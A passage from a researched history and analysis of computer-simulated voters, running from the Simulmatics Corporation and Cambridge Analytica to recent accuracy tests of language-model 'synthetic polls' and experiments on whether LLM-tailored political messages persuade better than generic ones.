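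Robert Kennedy is also the person most likely to have found the August report useful. In April he had opposed confronting the religious issue, and a computer study that supported confronting it might have reassured him. A note in his papers to that effect would be better evidence of influence than the Houston speech.

Statements from the two organizations are less useful. Simulmatics, which had services to sell, claimed that it had helped Kennedy win. The campaign had reason to protect the president-elect from the charge that a machine had told him what to think, and it decided to deny publicly that it had used the company. On the first page of *The Making of the President 1960*, the journalist Theodore White rejected the idea that politicians could leave their decisions to "great impersonal computers", without naming Simulmatics. But The New Yorker notes that he was close to the campaign,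 so he was not an independent witness. More recently, the Computer History Museum has described press accounts of the company's effect on the election as overstated.

### The alarm after the election

The public learned about the People Machine from Morgan's article in the January 1961 issue of *Harper's*, which reached newsstands in late December. *Before Google and Facebook* (Mnookin, 2020) summarizes the article as claiming that a top-secret computer had orchestrated Kennedy's narrow victory. Newspapers wrote of a "secret weapon". Lasswell's comparison with the atomic bomb also comes from Morgan's article.

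The response was almost entirely hostile, according to *The People Machine* by Dag Spicer of the Computer History Museum (2020). Critics thought the computer had given Kennedy an unfair and possibly sinister advantage, and they disliked seeing people sorted into categories as if they were things.

This first wave of alarm rested on little evidence that the People Machine had any effect. Kennedy had received some advice, done roughly what it recommended and won. The election was so close that almost anything that helped him could be called decisive.

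Morgan also had ties to the company. He was a friend of Greenfield's and had edited some of its reports, and a few months after the article appeared, Greenfield hired him to run public relations. *Harper's* returned to the subject in its September 1961 editor's column. The magazine's online archive files that column under "conflict of interests" and "objectivity", which suggests that Morgan's connections had become an embarrassment.

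The scandal was good for Simulmatics' business, and The New Republic reports that the company had a new set of corporate clients within months. Critics who called the machine dangerously powerful were repeating the company's own sales pitch, and their criticism might well have attracted businesses that wanted to influence customers.

Other critics had objections that did not depend on how well the machine worked. When Newton Minow sent Arthur Schlesinger Jr. the original proposal, Schlesinger replied that he shuddered at the idea of leaders having to get their words "cleared with the machine" before speaking. But he declined to obstruct it, because he believed in science and did not want to choke off new ideas. He worried that leaders would let a forecast decide what they say, which can happen even if the forecast is bad. The same worry applies equally to pollsters, and Kennedy was already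 paying for Harris's advice on which positions would win votes.

Eugene Burdick, a political theorist and novelist, had worked for Greenfield in 1956. Simulmatics asked him to join, but he instead wrote *The 480* (1964), a novel attacking a thinly disguised version of the company. In *We Don't Want the Program* (Lepore and boyd, 2020), an interview by the researcher danah boyd, Lepore explains Burdick's objection. In his view, citizens should vote for whoever can best represent everyone, which they can't do if they never hear what a candidate proposes for everyone. He thought a campaign that sends each type of voter a message written only for that type divides citizens against one another.

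Burdick's objection applies to tailoring messages to different voters, which Simulmatics hardly did for Kennedy. It would fit a campaign that told Ruth one thing about religion and a Catholic in Boston another, and kept each message from the other person. The objection was mostly wrong about the 1960 election, but it is more convincing as a warning about later campaigns.

Burdick also predicted that well-meaning people with computers might "radically reconstruct the American political system". The plot of his novel can't show whether they have. By the time the novel appeared, Simulmatics was in trouble. (Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Irving Kristol, who in 1964 called it "a struggling little company" that had found it difficult to make ends meet since its work for Kennedy.

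### What the company did next

Greenfield had always meant elections to be a demonstration of what the model could do. If it could predict votes, he reasoned, it could also predict what people would buy. Simulmatics gave advertising advice to Colgate-Palmolive and Ralston Purina, a maker of animal feed and breakfast cereal, and media advice to television stations.

Elections are unusually well documented. A forecaster can use census figures, decades of polls and official results for every county. As Lepore told boyd, "Democracy generates its own data". No archive held 100,000 comparable interviews about a product such as toothpaste. Lepore blames the company's failure on a shortage of data, which was worse outside politics. She adds that computers were too expensive to make the business practical.

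*The New York Times* hired the company to analyze data on election night, and according to Digital Trends, the company tried to predict an election for the newspaper. Simulmatics had spent weeks on its report for Kennedy, but a newspaper needs its answer within hours, so the slow computers that Lepore describes were a more serious handicap. The public could also check the forecast by the next morning, whereas a campaign might never find out that it had received bad advice about religion.

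In 1965 Simulmatics opened an office in Saigon. Pool's relationship with Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had helped it win a contract to assess the American effort to gain the support of Vietnamese villagers. The company promised to base its assessment on interviews and psychological profiles. Vietnam became its most profitable business, but its staff produced almost nothing useful.

The New Republic's account of the Saigon office mostly describes problems with staff and management, not computers. None of the American staff seemed willing or able to learn Vietnamese. They relied on local interpreters but told them almost nothing about the purpose of the research, so interviews floundered or wandered off the subject. Some managers spent more time building lavish facilities than doing research. After allegations of negligence and even fraud, the Defense Department shut the project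 down in 1967 and sent the team home. A better computer model would not have helped, because these interviews would have been its only data.

The company also did research for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Spicer describes projects that searched foreign newspapers and broadcasts for words that might indicate a coming revolution. This work needs few interviews, but someone must still show that the words appear more often before a revolution than at other times.

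Back in the United States, Simulmatics offered to predict riots. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a neighbor of Pool's who had joined the company as a consultant, got it a job in Rochester, New York. There it issued what it called an unqualified prediction of violence at about 11 p.m. on Sunday, July 23, 1967.

It is unclear whether any riot took place. Simulmatics insisted that one had, and that the police presence had defused it. If the company could count both a violent night and a quiet one as successes, the prediction did not test its model. Even a clear success would have been weak evidence in a summer when many American cities had riots. To judge the method, the city would have needed a list of predictions made in advance, including the nights when the company expected no violence.

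Opposition to the Vietnam War made the company's position worse. Students protested against Simulmatics and against Pool personally. Most of the scientists who had helped found the company refused to go to Vietnam, and some marched against the war. Spicer writes that the company served in many ways as a shell that concealed the part academics played in military research, which was what student protesters objected to. Simulmatics was bankrupt by August 1970.

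### Mailing lists and voter databases

Campaigns did find computers useful in these years, mostly for keeping lists. Creative Computing (1977), a magazine for computer hobbyists, describes firms that stored computer files of past and potential donors. A candidate with an environmental message would look for a firm with access to the membership list of the Sierra Club or a similar organization.

The article attributes part of the demand to campaign finance reform. The new laws stopped candidates from relying on a few rich supporters. They now needed small donations from many people, and a computer could keep track of the donors.

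People who use direct mail find out what worked, which users of the People Machine did not. In an invented example, a firm spends $2,500 on sending a letter to 10,000 members of an environmental group, and 2 percent of them reply with an average of $20. The mailing raises $4,000, for a profit of $1,500, and identifies 200 people who give money when asked. Writing to them again costs $50 and brings in $1,000 if a quarter of them give another $20. The firm can do all this without a theory of why these people give.

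The firm can also send two versions of the letter to randomly chosen halves of the list and keep the one that brings in more. By contrast, nobody in Ruth's voter type wrote to Simulmatics in 1960 to correct its estimate of her.

But success in fundraising is poor evidence that the same letters would persuade someone who was undecided. The Sierra Club member who sends $20 probably agreed with the candidate already. A mailing list can help a campaign raise much more money by reaching people like her, without making its arguments any more persuasive.

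Campaigns later combined such lists with voter files, which are databases built from official lists of registered voters. Unlike a voter type, which describes many people, each entry in a voter file identifies one person by name and address. Campaigns use these databases mainly to decide which voters to visit, call or send mail to.

*Why political mail is more indispensable than ever*, an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, describes how this targeting became more precise. A decade earlier, mail firms could usually choose recipients only by age, gender and neighborhood, with party registration and race available in some states. Better files, larger computers and commercial data then let them score individuals on their likely party preference, their chance of voting, and their views on issues such as abortion and guns. The article's author sold political mail, so it is better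 evidence of what firms offered than of how accurate the scores were.

These scores revive part of what Simulmatics tried to do by estimating opinions from a person's other traits. Unlike with Simulmatics, a canvasser can visit Ruth and discover that her score is wrong. Precise scores don't ensure that a campaign writes a separate message for each voter, because most campaigns have lacked the money and staff for highly personal outreach.

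### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, financed by the billionaire Robert Mercer, promised to combine this targeting with psychology. Its Facebook data came from an app that collected information from the people who installed it and from their friends, so a relatively small number of users exposed many others. According to The Saturday Evening Post, Wylie said the company built detailed psychological profiles to aim disinformation at the people most susceptible to it.

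In December 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users by telling them that an app would not collect their names or other identifying information, and then using it to collect their Facebook user IDs.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, finished investigating Cambridge Analytica in October 2020. It concluded that the company had mostly used well-known techniques and commonly available technology. The company's models had some success predicting the traits of people whose data they were trained on, but they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages also showed that some staff doubted the models and worried that the company's marketing exaggerated what it was doing.

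The British investigators found that Cambridge Analytica had not worked on the 2016 Brexit referendum, apart from some early inquiries involving data from the UK Independence Party. This corrects a common account. The New Republic, for example, quotes Lepore comparing Simulmatics with what Cambridge Analytica sold to both the Trump campaign and the campaign for Brexit.

Both regulators investigated whether the company had broken the rules on personal data, and neither measured how many votes it changed. The public argument often confused these two questions, much as the argument about Simulmatics had in 1961. The use of private information without permission was a good reason for alarm even if the advertisements had no effect, but it was not evidence that they had decided an election.

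Trump's victory is also weak evidence that his side had the better technology. Hillary Clinton's campaign relied heavily on data too, and its models predicted that she would win the closely fought Midwestern states. The New Republic suggests that misplaced faith in those models may have affected the result as much as Cambridge Analytica did. That is speculative, but it suggests that a simulation can matter by misleading the campaign that pays for it, even if it persuades no voters.

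### Ancestor or footnote

Lepore regards Simulmatics as an ancestor of today's data industry. Kramer's *History Does Not Compute* reports that she calls it "Cold War America's Cambridge Analytica" and "the missing link in the history of technology". She does not mean that its machine worked, and she told boyd that she is interested in the degree to which others have since done well everything the company did badly.

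"Ancestor" could mean that Simulmatics had the idea first or that later companies got the idea from it. The 1959 proposal is good evidence that Simulmatics had the idea first. Showing that later companies got it from Simulmatics requires finding people or methods that carried it forward. Kramer gives one example, Pool's later books about communications technology. Stewart Brand, an influential writer on computing, celebrated these books in the 1980s, and they became important texts for a libertarian group that campaigned on internet policy in the 1990s. That connects Pool to later beliefs about technology and how governments should treat it, but it doesn't connect the 480 voter types to Facebook's advertising system.

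Almost everyone forgot the company, which is also a problem for the second meaning. Lepore came across its story when she opened a box in an archive at MIT. Engineers who had never heard of Simulmatics could easily have had the same idea for the same reasons once they had enough data and faster computers.

*SimPolitics* (McKelvey, 2026) traces efforts to handle politics with computers from the 1960s to the late 1980s. Fenwick McKelvey, who studies technology policy at Concordia University in Montreal, began the project after finding a 1972 book, *Computers and Political Campaigning*, in a university library. He recalls that Simulmatics was one of the book's cases but received only a footnote before the book went on to databases, direct mail and other more routine technologies. He considers these more remarkable than Simulmatics.

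McKelvey has the better explanation of how campaigns changed. Campaigns kept buying mailing lists and voter files for decades, while Simulmatics lasted less than twelve years. Polling lasted too, and the JFK Library's *A Tale of Two Campaigns* describes Harris's polls for the 1960 campaign as a model for later races. Continued use doesn't prove that any of these methods won votes, since campaigns can waste money for a long time, but it does show which ones campaign managers thought were worth paying for.

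Lepore is more convincing about what people wanted from the technology. A database of donors does not explain why anyone would hope to test a speech on simulated voters before giving it. People still hoped to do this after Simulmatics, the first company to sell the idea, had failed, and Cambridge Analytica's clients were paying for something similar.

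## Accuracy tests of voters simulated by language models

Voters simulated by language models are fairly accurate on questions that people answer along party lines, such as whether they approve of the president. They are much less accurate on most other questions and for particular groups of voters. In the best public test so far, on fourteen Senate races in November 2026, the simulated voters were somewhat less accurate than ordinary polls from the same date.

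### From a population table to a forecast

The method follows the outline of the 1960 simulation. It starts from a population table, which lists combinations of traits and the number of adults who have each. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes the table used for the Senate test, which has 21 million cells, compared with 480 voter types in 1960. Researchers draw personas from such a table at random, in proportion to how common each combination is. If one Iowa voter in 500 shares Ruth's traits, a draw of 1,000 Iowans will include about two personas like her.

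The US census does not record party, so researchers have to combine sources. *ElectionSim* takes age, sex and race from the Census Bureau, and party and ideology from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters before and after each presidential election. Neither source gives a reliable count of, say, young Asian Republicans in Ohio, so the researchers start with a rough table. They scale its rows to match the age totals, then its columns to match the party totals. The second adjustment disturbs the first, so they repeat both until all the totals nearly match.

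Each persona then becomes a prompt for the language model. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) includes one full prompt. It describes a Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina who earns less than $25,000, calls himself a very liberal independent, did not vote in 2024, and gets his political news from television. The model answers sixteen survey questions as this man.

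Researchers commonly get a probability for each answer in one of two ways. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, complete sentences such as "In 2016, I voted for". They added up the probabilities of all the words that meant Clinton and, separately, of all those that meant Trump. If the Clinton words totaled 0.36 and the Trump words 0.24, with the rest on irrelevant words, the persona's chance of voting for Clinton would be 0.36 ÷ 0.60, or 60 percent. Morris and colleagues instead asked the model to write out a probability for each answer. The model generates that number as text, so it may not match the probabilities the program uses to pick words.

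The last step is post-stratification, as in 1960, except that the figure for each type of person comes from the language model instead of old interviews.

### What still comes from surveys

Simulmatics needed some 100,000 interviews to fill its table of opinions, and many cells were still nearly empty. A language model can produce an estimate for any cell. Argyle and colleagues, for example, could add church attendance to their prompts without interviewing more churchgoers. But the model will also produce an estimate for a group that hardly appears in its training text. The data on that group can be as sparse as in 1960, and the gap is harder to notice because there is no count of interviews for each cell.

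Surveys also supply much of the information in the prompt. Verasight adjusted its table to match the 2024 election results and the Pew Research Center's survey estimates of party identification. For their earlier test, Morris and colleagues drew personas from census records and used about 15,000 interviews to estimate each one's party, ideology, past vote, view of the economy and news habits. They estimated that such interviews cost $65,000 to $70,000. In the prompt, they also told the model that real people say "don't know" 2 to 5 percent of the time on presidential approval and 18 to 35 percent of the time on obscure policies.

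A company that stopped interviewing people would soon have an outdated table. If many voters left a party, the company's personas would still support that party until someone ran a new survey.

### The early tests

Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each person in the ANES and compared GPT-3's predicted vote with the vote that person reported. The backstories included party and ideology. This table shows how often the two agreed:

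| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3 was excellent at predicting the votes of people whose party made their choice easy to guess. For pure independents in 2020, its accuracy was close to random guessing, which would be right about 50 percent of the time with two candidates. When the researchers removed traits from the backstories, no single trait accounted for all of the accuracy, but party was more predictive than ideology.

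GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have contained the 2020 result. GPT-3 matched individual respondents' votes as well as it had for earlier elections, but its estimate of the overall vote was less accurate. It estimated Trump's share at 47.2 percent, compared with 41.2 percent among the people surveyed. This was an error of 6 points, up from 1.3 points for 2012.

Most political questions are less tied to party than a presidential vote is. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested nine models on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 American groups. A model's score is lower the further its answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's distribution of answers. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses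 "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of three, so it scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

On most topics, the models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. They represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons particularly badly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought it modestly closer to that group but did not fix any of these gaps. One model trained to follow human preferences gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. These models are now very old, so their scores matter less than the finding that a model can represent a group badly even when told to answer as one of its members.

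Simulated answers can also be wrong when their average is right. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to answer as each of 7,530 ANES respondents about thirty times, rating how warmly they felt toward groups such as Democrats, immigrants and Christians from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied too little. For example, if three real voters rate a group at 20, 50 and 80, and their simulated counterparts rate it at 45, 50 and 55, both averages are 50, but the simulation understates how much the voters disagree.

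Bisbee and colleagues also estimated how each trait, such as age or income, related to people's ratings when the other traits were held constant. In 48 percent of cases, the estimates from the simulated and real data differed significantly, and in about a third of those cases they had opposite signs. A campaign using simulated data might conclude, for example, that older voters are warmer toward immigrants when they are cooler.

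The same prompt also gave different results in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had changed the model in between. A campaign whose simulated support dropped over those months could not have known whether voters or the model had changed.

### Elections the model has already read about

Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, show how misleading a test on a past election can be. They asked a model, without using personas, what share of the vote each candidate would win in each state. For 2020, its answers were off by less than half a percentage point on average, far closer than any pollster gets. The obvious explanation is that the results were in the training text. For 2024, which had not happened yet, the same method gave Kamala Harris a 95 percent chance of beating Trump, but she lost.

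Persona prompts make this kind of recall less direct. GPT-4o's training text covered the 2020 election, but in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, the model still missed the state results by an average of 22.8 points when the personas had only demographic traits. The error fell to 5.2 points after the researchers added the parties' platforms and had the model infer each persona's ideology before voting. These changes may have improved the method, but the researchers also knew the 2020 result, and repeatedly revising a simulation of a known election is likely to produce a version that fits it.

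*ElectionSim* got the winner right in 47 of 51 contests in 2020 (the fifty states and the District of Columbia). It built its simulated voters from tweets posted up to December 29, 2020, nearly two months after the vote. A forecaster who copied the 2016 map would have got 46 right, only one fewer, because just five states changed sides between 2016 and 2020.

One remedy is to choose a model trained before the election. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) simulates the 2024 vote using a model whose training data ends in June of that year. The result could not have been in the training data, but the researchers still knew it. Their benchmark also differed from the national vote. Of the 2,882 ANES respondents they kept, 53 percent had voted for Harris and 45 percent for Trump, although Trump won more votes nationally. A simulation could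 therefore match these respondents perfectly and still get the national result wrong.

### Verasight's tests before the election

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated voters are a poor substitute. After the 2026 election, it advertised that national polls using its data had come closer to the House popular vote than the polling averages had. Its tests are still useful because they are recent and it describes its methods in detail, including the full prompts for one test. Academic researchers who don't sell surveys have found similar problems.

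*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports the company's first test, which compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 real respondents. The best estimate of Trump's approval rating was about 4 points off. Across all the models tested, errors on Trump approval and voting intentions for Congress ranged from 4 to 23 points, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The simulation also put the wrong side ahead on a question that few pollsters had asked, about local zoning rules.

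More information about each person did not reliably improve accuracy. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns added people's voting history and one of their political attitudes, and switched to a newer model, GPT-5. Some estimates improved and others got worse. Errors were larger still in Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, which went beyond politics. The company put questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers to 2,000 adults and their simulated counterparts. On 52 of these questions, about subjects such as politics, health care, education and technology, the simulated share choosing each answer was wrong by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

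For their June 2026 test, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulation they could. It was off by 2.1 points on Trump's approval rating and 1.8 on the vote for Congress, about the difference one would expect from repeating a real poll of 1,000 people. Across all sixteen questions, the average error was 6.6 points. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on a question about how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after the model's training ended.

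The errors were 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, about twice the overall error. Simulated voters in both parties favored their own party less than real voters did, so the errors partly canceled in the national total. A campaign that checked only that total would have missed the larger errors within each party.

Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a real poll, ten times as many respondents would cut the random error by about two thirds. More personas cannot correct an error that the model makes for all of them, just as more interviews could not have corrected Simulmatics's assumptions about Protestant Democrats. Adding a briefing on current news made most answers less accurate, because the personas all moved toward the national opinion that the briefing described.

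### The 2026 Senate races

The November test is much better evidence than any test on a past election, because the results could not have been in the model's training data or known to the researchers. Verasight drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 competitive states and used GPT-6-sol, an advanced OpenAI model, to estimate how each would vote. It froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. The errors below are in the margin between the two main candidates, measured against preliminary returns from November 5.

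| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Predicting one more winner correctly out of 14 is almost no evidence of greater accuracy. The difference in error is better evidence, though with so few races some of it could be luck.

About half of the simulation's disadvantage came from its stronger Republican lean. Subtracting the square of the average lean from the square of the root-mean-square error, then taking the square root, gives the typical error that remains once the lean is removed. This is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulated voters and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1 points, for the polls. Without the lean in either method, the polls' typical error would have been smaller by about 1 point instead of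 2.

A campaign could not safely have made that correction, because it would not have known which way to adjust. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated the 2026 House vote using richer personas with biographies, memories of political events and, in some cases, exposure to news. Their simulation gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Even if the polls understated the Democrats by 4 or 5 points, the simulation was still 5 or 6 points too Democratic. Verasight's simulation erred toward the Republicans, possibly because Verasight fitted its table to the 2024 results and voters then moved toward the Democrats.

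Pollsters can also poll again closer to the election, an advantage that a comparison five weeks out does not capture. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, checked the final surveys of five pollsters in up to six of the closest Senate races. The most accurate pollster missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points and the least accurate by 7.15. These plain averages cover fewer races and tend to be smaller than root-mean-square errors for the same misses. Still, the best late polls were clearly much more accurate than the simulation, though the worst were not obviously better.

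These results can't be fairly compared with the 1960 correlation of .82. A uniform lean toward one party doesn't affect a correlation but is included in full in a root-mean-square error. A correlation also depends on how much the margins vary across states. Suppose a forecaster's errors are typically 8 points and unrelated to the results. Across states whose margins typically vary by 20 points, the correlation between forecasts and results would be about .93. Across close races whose margins vary by only 6 points, the same errors would give a correlation of .60. Verasight chose competitive races, so even an equally good simulation would probably have had a lower correlation than one that also covered safe states. A fair comparison would need the root-mean-square error for 1960, or both correlations for the same kind of states.

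### Results from the companies and newer methods

The companies that sell simulated voters have published little that can be checked. The best known is Aaru, which investors have valued at $1 billion. According to *AI polls are fake polls* (2026), an article on Silver Bulletin, the statistician Nate Silver's website, Aaru's last 2024 forecasts had Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. Aaru gave her a 50.5 percent chance of winning the election, while Silver Bulletin's poll-based forecast gave her 48.2 percent on the same day. One election can't show which of two forecasts this close to 50 percent was better. Aaru says its models have since improved and are more accurate than polls. A report from Aaru and the consulting firm EY gives two examples, but neither was a prediction made in advance.

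Electric Twin, a British competitor, makes a more modest claim. Its co-founder Ben Warner said that simulation would probably not be more accurate than asking people how they will vote. The company runs several models and prompts for each simulated person, averages the predictions, and adds data that its clients already hold about their audience. Warner showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which this approach beat the method from a recent academic paper. He also argues, reasonably, that academics' failures do not prove that a company with more time and money will fail.

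Another approach gives the model a real person's answers to some questions and has it predict that person's answers to others. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Taiwanese survey taken after the January 2024 election. Three models were given 28 of each person's answers and asked to predict 14 more. The best model was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for an ordinary statistical program that had learned from about 960 other respondents.

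Ku and colleagues stress that the language model came close to the trained program's accuracy without any such examples. But always guessing the most common answer would have been right 46.6 percent of the time. The language model therefore made less than half of the trained program's improvement over that guess, even though its prompt included the overall distribution of answers. A separate program that used only demographic traits scored 47.0 percent, hardly better than guessing. This result counts against persona prompts like Ruth's that contain little more than region, religion and income. The trained program's answers also varied too little, so this fault is not limited to language models.

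Researchers can also use a small human survey to correct a large simulation. Suppose 60 percent of 10,000 simulated voters support a policy. A researcher interviews 500 real people and finds that 50 percent support it, while 58 percent of the simulated versions of those people do. The simulation is 8 points too high for this group, so the researcher lowers the overall estimate from 60 to 52 percent. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that this makes the corrected estimate valid but not the individual simulated answers. If a campaign asks a simulated voter why she supports the policy, the correction does not make her reasons more reliable. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) also suggest combining language models with surveys instead of replacing surveys with them.

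### The errors that matter for persuasion

A campaign can tolerate some errors that would ruin an election forecast. If 80 percent of trade unionists and 30 percent of young renters support a candidate, a simulation that is 6 points too low for every group gives 74 and 24 percent. That error may lead to a forecast of the wrong winner, but the campaign can still tell where its support is strongest.

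Compressed differences between groups are more misleading. In the same example, a simulation that pulls both groups toward the middle might give 65 and 45 percent. The order is right, but the young renters now look almost evenly divided. The campaign might spend money trying to persuade them when most firmly oppose its candidate, or send both groups the same leaflet because they look similar.

Verasight found this kind of compression in the 2026 test, which compared its simulated groups with the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation usually got the direction of a difference right, such as which of two groups was more Democratic, but made the difference too small. The correlation between the simulation and the poll was .79. Compression alone would leave the correlation at 1, so the simulation must also have misplaced some groups relative to others.

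*A Large-Scale Simulation* reports the opposite problem, that its models exaggerated differences by gender, race and education. Both results may be right. The study had each persona choose a party, which can make a divided group look unanimous if every persona gives the most likely answer. Asking for probabilities, as Verasight did, avoids this exaggeration but can produce figures too close to 50 percent. A campaign could therefore see a group as united or divided depending on how it worded the prompt.

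Verasight's largest errors were among young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. Many of the voters a campaign hopes to persuade or bring to the polls belong to these groups. Simulated voters are most accurate for strong partisans, whose votes a campaign can usually predict without a simulation. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, since the CNN poll is itself an estimate and these groups are also hard for pollsters to reach. But GPT-3 was also less accurate for independents in 2020, so the weakness is probably real.

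Language models are also likely to be wrong about voters who side with different parties on different issues. Natalie Jackson, a pollster quoted by Silver Bulletin, gives the example of people in Arizona and Nevada who voted in 2024 both for Trump and to expand abortion rights. Simulmatics tried to model such cross-pressured voters. A language model that guesses their views from their party will tend to get one of the two votes wrong. Silver adds that a model won't reflect a recent change of opinion within a small group unless someone interviews people in that group.

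John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin that simulated respondents in early experiments could not be made as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. In 1960 the campaign most needed to know how many Protestants would vote against a Catholic. If simulated voters express less of this prejudice than real ones, a simulation would underestimate that number, and the campaign might see little risk in a speech that would lose it votes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that people could use simulated publics to test manipulative messages on a large scale. Those tests could also be wrong if the messages exploit prejudice, because simulated voters might reject an appeal that would work on real ones.

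## Experiments on whether tailored messages persuade more

Language models can change people's political opinions, but tailoring the message seems to add little. In the largest experiment so far, a conversation with a model moved opinion by about 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point. Some smaller experiments found bigger gains from tailoring, but several of them compared the tailored message with a badly matched one, or asked people to rate messages without measuring whether opinions changed.

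### What to compare a tailored message with

Suppose a language model writes Ruth a letter about trade that mentions her farm and her church. A researcher could compare its effect with the effect of sending her no letter, a letter written for everyone, or a letter tailored to someone else, such as a young renter in Chicago.

Measuring the gain from tailoring requires a comparison with a generic letter. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment that lacked this comparison. Every persuasive text drew on the reader's age, gender, education and political orientation. Only the control group read texts without personal details, and those texts were neutral. The experiment can therefore show which model persuades best, but not whether the personal details helped.

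Comparing a tailored letter with one meant for somebody else tests whether the match between letter and reader matters. The match can matter even if a tailored letter persuades no better than a generic one, because a badly matched letter may do worse than either.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made all three comparisons in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Participants first reported traits such as their age, gender and party. GPT-4, one of the most capable models at the time, then wrote messages of about 200 words using a participant's real traits, a false set of traits or no personal information. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved support for a position, relative to a control group.

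| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to somebody else | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On NATO, the generic message did better than both messages tailored to the reader and messages tailored to somebody else. Messages tailored to the reader did almost 5 points better than those tailored to somebody else, so an experiment without the generic message would have made tailoring look effective.

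On average, tailored messages did slightly worse than generic ones. If the two were equally persuasive, a difference that large would arise by chance about 23 percent of the time, so the result doesn't show that tailoring hurts. The implied 95 percent interval runs roughly from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.8, which is consistent with a small gain but not a large one. Messages tailored to nine traits did no better than messages tailored to one, and each additional trait changed the effect by 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

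Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive arguments may be the same for nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may have misrepresented or stereotyped the beliefs of people with particular traits. The accuracy tests of simulated voters make the second explanation plausible, since a model that gets Ruth's opinions wrong when it answers as her will probably also get them wrong when it writes to her.

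### When tailoring can gain anything

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Write e(g,m) for the effect of message m on segment g, and w(g) for that segment's share of the voters. The largest possible gain from tailoring is

G = Σ w(g) × [the best e(g,m) for that segment] − [the best single message's Σ w(g) × e(g,m)].

Suppose half the voters live in the country and half in cities. A message about food prices moves rural voters by 6 points and city voters by 2, while a message about jobs moves rural voters by 3 and city voters by 4. The food message is the better single message, with an average effect of 4 points. Sending each segment the message that moves it more gives an average of 5, so G is 1 point.

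If the food message moved city voters by 5 points instead of 2, it would be the better message for both segments and G would be zero. Rural voters would still be easier to persuade, so a campaign short of money might target them, but it would have no reason to write them a separate message.

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues looked for such differences in 2022 using ready-made video advertisements. According to MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 people took part in the first phase, which covered an immigration bill and a universal basic income. Each person either watched one of many advertisements or saw only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to identify which advertisement worked best overall and which worked best on people with particular traits. In the second phase, they randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to see the best overall advertisement,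 one picked at random, one picked for their traits, or only the basic information.

Choosing each person's advertisement by a single trait, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. If the best single advertisement moved opinion by 2 points, choosing by trait would move it by 3.4. This is the strongest evidence that tailoring can work, because the researchers used a demanding baseline and measured support for the policy itself. But the gain varied considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Choosing by up to four traits was no more effective than choosing by one, which the sparse cell problem may partly explain.

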